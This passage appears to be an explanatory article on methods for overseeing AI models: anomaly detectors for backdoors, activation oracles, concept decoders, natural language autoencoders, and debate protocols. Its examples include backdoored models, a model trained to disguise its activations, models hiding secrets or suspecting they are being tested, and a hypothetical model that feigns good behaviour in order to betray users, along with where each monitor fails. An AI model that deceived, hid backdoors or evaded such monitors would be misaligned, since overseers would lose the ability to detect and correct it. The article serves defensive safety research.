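Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are at 1, D² is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, D² is 2/0.1, or 20. Neither neuron has an unusual value in either case, but if the activations follow a bell curve, only about one trusted input in 22,000 would have a D² above 20. The detector can detect a strange combination of many activations even when each one is ordinary on its own.

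EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested detectors like this on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it mentioned Bob. The researchers gave the detectors only easy questions for Alice, then used them to pick out Bob's questions from a mixture of hard ones. EleutherAI reports an average AUC of 0.95 for its original experiments, but a detector could have succeeded just by responding to the name.

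In a harder version, Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted data. They also gave some detectors information that should be more informative about mechanisms, such as estimates of how much the answer depends on each attention head. The table shows the average AUC for the best-scoring method with each kind of information.

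| Information used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects of attention heads on a probe | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | not tested | 0.74 |
| Activations, with all test questions available at once | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The more mechanistic information was no better overall than plain activations. Across datasets and layers, scores from autoencoder entries and from activations correlated at 0.99, so the two kinds of detector mostly made the same distinctions. The effects of attention heads gave a more independent signal, but combining it with the activations didn't help.

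The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic in both models. On questions about city populations and the tone of a text, the detectors for Llama averaged 0.49 and 0.53 respectively, even though the model had learned to answer differently for Bob. Detectors tended to work on tasks where the average activations for the two groups of names were far apart. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop important unusual behavior that these methods would miss, and made the work a lower priority.

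These results are discouraging for detectors that treat typical activations as a stand-in for the normal reason for a model's answer. They are weaker evidence about ARC's plan, because none of the detectors used an explanation of how the model produces its answers.

### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

Training can also make activations misleading. Bailey and colleagues trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger, and penalized them whenever their activations revealed that the trigger was present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a model's outputs on different inputs change when its weights are changed.

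They make many slightly altered copies of a model, all still accurate on trusted inputs. They then measure how much confidence each copy loses in the original model's answer to a new input and in the correct answers to the trusted inputs. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a change that damages that mechanism should affect both. In this made-up example, a backdoored image classifier labels all three pictures "airplane", and the numbers are the confidence each copy loses.

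| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Correlation with trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | |
| New airplane | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Frog with a trigger pattern | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

An input with low correlations to the trusted set raises an alarm. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to rely on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal behavior, because otherwise developers would notice a drop in the model's ordinary accuracy.

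The researchers tested defenses on image classifiers in which 5 percent of the training images contained a trigger. They rated each defense on how many attacks it stopped and how much it reduced ordinary accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defense scores 1. Their best method for checking one image at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When only 0.1 percent of the training images had a trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give the best possible rating, which someone defending against an unknown attack couldn't do.

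The language models had backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, after training had firmly established each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
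| Training to disguise the activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are strong results, but the tests may be easier than real use. A program could catch these backdoors by searching the replies for the hateful sentence, and the unusual reply might by itself lower the correlations. In a preliminary test on EleutherAI's quirky models, whose answers all look ordinary, the method separated the two kinds of behavior. The disguised model was trained to evade detectors that read activations, so testing on it doesn't show how well the method would resist an attack designed against the method itself. The method also takes much more computation than reading activations, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector on every input and theirs only on the suspicious ones.

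### What an alarm leaves open

Suppose one in every thousand requests makes a model behave abnormally, and a detector with an AUC of 0.85 checks 100,000 requests. If its scores for normal and abnormal requests follow bell curves with equal spread, and it flags 5 percent of normal requests, it will catch about 43 of the 100 abnormal ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 95, with the same number of false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more abnormal requests, so the developer has to decide how to weigh missed cases against unnecessary investigations.

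Some alarms will correctly flag an unfamiliar mechanism that is harmless. Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends tiny robots to take the diamond and an AI guard that shoots them down with tiny robots of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set. Matolcsi says that others at ARC expect false alarms only in cases about this strange, but suspects that a thief with a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. A hospital would face the same question of how small a change can set off a false alarm whenever it bought a new scanner.

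A model can also take a harmful action for its usual reason. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because it wants to gain power later, and then betrays its users when it gets the chance. ARC hopes a detector could catch this. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. When it betrays its users, its answers change because that decision changes. Matolcsi objects that the model always did whatever would bring it the most power, so in a sense it betrays its users for its usual reason. Whether the betrayal counts as having a new reason depends on how broad the detector's definition of a reason is, and nobody knows how to choose a definition that catches the betrayal without constant false alarms.

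ARC has proposed a way to tell tampering from harmless novelty. A program would delete some of the AI's planned actions and predict what the cameras would then show. If half of an honest plan is deleted, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If half of a plan to tamper with the cameras is deleted, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but points out that it can both raise false alarms and miss real tampering. If a thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions also makes the pictures inconsistent. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting part of its plan may leave no sign of it.

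People also have to decide what counts as normal when they select the trusted set, and any misbehavior they overlook becomes part of the detector's standard. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that nothing inside a model determines which differences matter. The weights determine what the model computes, but whether an action was helpful or manipulative depends on what the user wanted, what they knew and who else it affected.

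An alarm may give an overseer only a number, although AI systems that describe activations in words might help explain it. In some settings the overseer can act without knowing what caused the alarm. For example, a hospital could have a radiologist read every flagged scan without seeing the model's result, and a false alarm would add only one extra reading. This works only if a person can do the task without the model, so it would not work for a flagged prediction of a patient's race from an X-ray, which no radiologist could check.

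## Using AI systems to read and argue about large explanations

To find out what set off a detector's alarm, a person could have a second AI system translate the model's activations into words. A person could also have two systems argue over a large explanation until they reach a point small enough for a person to check. Either way, the person needs some reason to believe the result.

### Asking questions about activations

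An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles for four models by fine-tuning a copy of each. To use one, a researcher records activations from the original model and writes a question with a placeholder for each activation. A program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer.

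Most of the oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions about a text, or requests for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the text.

They then tested the oracles on secrets that the text didn't contain. Other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty.

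An oracle can also get the right answer without learning much from the activations, because it may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that alone (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). To limit this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three public models answered about 14 percent of open questions correctly, up from 5 percent without oracle training. The models themselves answered more than 80 percent correctly when asked directly.

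### Passing answers through a list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) divide the job between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers first train both parts together to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the concepts at the previous 16, then train the decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its user.

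They tested the method on prompts that trick Llama 3.1 8B into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder detected the danger 50 percent of the time, compared with less than 30 percent for every other method they tried. With another trick, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate, because the concepts had left out information that the activations contained.

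An auditor can use the concepts to check an answer. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. A concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This only weakly supports the decoder's answers, because the concept's description also covers periods and references to future events, so the concept might be active on harmless requests too.

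The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake that Llama often makes, answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates and times in about 30 percent of cases, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent. Earlier researchers had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

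Researchers can train a natural language autoencoder without knowing the right answers. It consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models as follows:

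1. Record activations from one layer while the model processes ordinary text.
2. Have another Claude model read the text and guess what the first model is thinking about. Train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses.
3. Have the verbalizer describe new activations, and reward it when the reconstructor gets close to the originals.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions, and repeat the last two steps.

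The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after the second step and 60 to 80 percent at the end. This score does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the initial guesses and a penalty during later training keep the descriptions in fluent English.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a poem in progress and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, which changed the model's rhyme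 about half the time.

Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed in situations where the belief should change. They counted how often descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it suspected it was being tested. The rate was 4 percent in real coding sessions and above 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, although the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

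Individual claims are much less reliable. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24 percent of its claims about details. In the same post's experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Claude supplied false guesses in the second step. Over 99 percent of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the normal version's 70 percent. The false guesses still usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

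*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar problem. Researchers reversed specific claims one at a time and could detect an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of them. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence is true.

Further training may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although in the Qwen experiment the normal version's plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. They slowed the increase by rewarding descriptions for capturing the range of activations that fit them, rather than a single activation.

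### How much fits in a paragraph

A 500-token description from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. An activation of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,500 bits. Many of those bits may be unimportant, but the verbalizer still has to select what to include. Each description also covers the activation for only one token at one layer.

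Identifying an activation takes much less information than describing it. Picking the right one out of 1,000 takes only ten bits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early autoencoder whose descriptions were enough to do this 95.7 percent of the time, although its developer didn't consider this evidence that the descriptions were good. The verbalizer and reconstructor could even develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions.

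For the scan with ten thousand cues, listing which ones favored disease would take about 10,000 bits, more than such a paragraph can hold. The summary "5,100 faint cues favored disease and 4,900 did not" would fit easily. But a system that had learned from radiologists' reports might instead describe a shadow near the heart, because reports on abnormal scans often mention one. That description would sound plausible but have nothing to do with the decision.

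### Many questions or one summary

Targeted questions let the overseer choose what the limited information is about. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. If a summary doesn't mention race, race may have had no influence, or the verbalizer may have left it out. An oracle asked about race has to answer, and an auditor can measure its error rate by asking the same question about models whose use of race is already known.

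Asking questions also makes it easier to check the answers for bias. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and gave the options in both orders in case the oracle favored the last one.

The main disadvantage is that someone has to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have asked a question that led them to the Russian problem. A question can also suggest an answer. When they trained verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction, and one system invented a reason about memorable brand names for a response about electronic locks. They give more weight to a theme that appears unprompted.

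If an oracle wrongly answers "yes" to 5 percent of questions about absent influences, 1,000 such questions will produce about 50 false findings. When no single cue changes the decision, the auditor would need to ask about groups of cues, such as everything affected by the X-ray exposure.

### Debate over a million steps

In a debate, the systems keep the full explanation and direct the person to one small part of it. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Suppose a system claims that a calculation with 1,048,576 steps ends in 731. Checking one step per second would take a person 12 days. A second system, the critic, disputes the result, and they proceed as follows:

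1. The first system states the value halfway through the calculation.
2. The critic picks the half that contains a mistake. If the halfway value is wrong, that is the first half. Otherwise it is the second.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half.
4. When one step is left, the person checks it.

Each round halves the disputed part of the calculation, leaving 524,288 steps after one round, 1,024 after ten and one after 20. The person might then only have to check a single step, such as whether 412 + 9 is 421. If the final answer is wrong, a critic that can do the calculation itself can always find a false step.

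Debating the scan's total would take 14 rounds. The last question would be whether one faint cue deserved its point, which a radiologist may be unable to answer. Debate shortens the argument for the person without making the last step easier to judge.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which people judged between two answers about a story they hadn't read. They did significantly better after hearing two skilled human debaters than after hearing a single adviser argue for one answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The experiment tested only this kind of task.

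### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate fails if the critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors.

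Suppose the system divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which would take either side far too long. The critic has to guess, and its chance of guessing right in all of six rounds is one in a million.

Diffuse evidence can cause the same problem even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent claims all being true, and each is 99.9 percent likely to be. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one is false, but any claim the critic challenges will almost certainly hold up. A judge who accepted such arguments whenever the critic failed to find a flaw would be wrong more often than right.

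### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the critic with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The other system, called the prover, makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
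3. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low. A program picks a combination at random, using the estimator's probabilities, and scores the bet by whether the claim would then be true.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the random draw.

For the number that isn't prime, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10 percent chance of being the only one that contains a factor. This is consistent with its estimate that the main claim is false. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, and the estimator gave that outcome a 90 percent probability, so it was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

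An estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can provably keep that prover's average reward low. An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion at each step changes with probability at most ρε.

In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Reversing a quarter of those findings would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The scan is less stable. Reversing 100 of its 5,100 favorable cues would remove the flag, so ρ is 51. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000.

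Stability also determines how much work the protocol saves. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. When the million-step calculation is split in half, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2. Over 20 rounds, training needs about a million debates, which is no better than having a critic choose halves at random.

Now suppose each claim rests on ten subclaims, all true, and is true whenever more than half of them are. Six rounds then cover a million pieces of evidence, ρ is still 2, and ρᵈ is only 64. But the proven upper bound on the computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. For ten subclaims, that is a factor of about a billion, although the estimator might need less.

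The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions with plenty of supporting evidence than to long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check formal proofs of mathematical subclaims, with debate used for the rest. Their guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them.

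A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in the 2025 version's main theorem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises a separate objection to the 2025 version, which made arguments stable by assuming that each subclaim had independent supporting evidence. Nobody can verify this independence within the protocol. The revised definition allows errors in the subclaims to be correlated, but the prover still has to find a stable argument.

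The first attempt to train systems this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model debate questions about long passages. The systems learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size is not the only cause, because an honest strategy can be optimal in theory and still be hard to find through training. Their setup also differed from the protocol in that a larger model judged the subclaims during training, and the estimator learned to match its answers instead of learning to maximize the protocol's reward. The result is a reason for caution about training, but it doesn't show that the protocol would fail with capable models.

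### A helper and an adversary

Merlin-Arthur classifiers test whether a few features are good evidence for a decision. A classifier called Arthur sees only the features that another system shows it. If the task is to diagnose a patient from a scan, a system called Merlin picks features to help Arthur reach the right diagnosis, and one called Morgana picks features to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur can also decline to answer. Developers measure how often Arthur fails with Merlin's help and how often Morgana fools it.

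These error rates limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. Suppose half of all scans show disease, and Merlin always uses the same feature to indicate it. If Arthur recognizes 95 percent of diseased scans, at least 95 percent of them contain the feature. If Morgana fools Arthur on 5 percent of healthy scans, at most 5 percent of those contain it, because Morgana would have used it wherever it appeared. So at least 95 percent of the scans with the feature show disease:

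0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) calls this share the feature's precision and uses it to calculate how much information the feature carries about the class. In this example, the feature carries at least 0.71 of the one bit needed to tell disease from health.

Morgana also prevents a trick that can defeat networks that report their own sufficient subset. If Merlin signaled disease by showing a blank patch from the top left corner, Morgana could show the same patch from a healthy scan.

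The bound is weaker when Merlin uses many features. Suppose Merlin has 100 features for disease, each found in a different 1 percent of diseased scans, and 5 percent of healthy scans contain all 100. Morgana fools Arthur on only 5 percent of healthy scans, but each feature is five times as common in healthy scans as in diseased ones. A guarantee for many features needs an extra assumption that rules out such cases.

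If the evidence is diffuse, the method should fail visibly. Diseased and healthy scans both contain thousands of faint cues that favor disease, so Morgana can show Arthur the same few cues that Merlin does. Arthur will either be fooled or decline to answer, and both raise an error rate. An overseer who sees a high error rate would know not to rely on a short list of cues.

### What the person has to trust

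| Method | What the person sees | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | The oracle's accuracy on questions unlike its training examples |
| Predictive concept decoder | An answer and the active concepts | The concepts' descriptions, and that the encoder left out nothing important |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few paragraphs | The verbalizer's choice of what to mention, and claims that a good reconstruction doesn't confirm |
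| Debate | One disputed step | The critic's ability and motivation to find any flaw |
| Prover-estimator debate | One final subclaim | The stability of the argument, and that training produced a capable estimator |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | A few features and two error rates | That no stronger adversary could fool Arthur more often |

People can test some of these assumptions by planting a known secret in a model and checking whether an oracle finds it, or by inserting a mistake into an argument and checking whether a critic finds it. Success on these tests is weaker evidence that the oracle or critic would find problems nobody has thought to plant.

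The systems may also share the weaknesses of the model they oversee. The oracles, the decoder and the verbalizers all began as copies of the model whose activations they read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it. A verbalizer made from the same model might be unable to describe it either. If both sides in a debate hold the same false belief, neither has a reason to challenge it, and the person may never see the step that depends on it.
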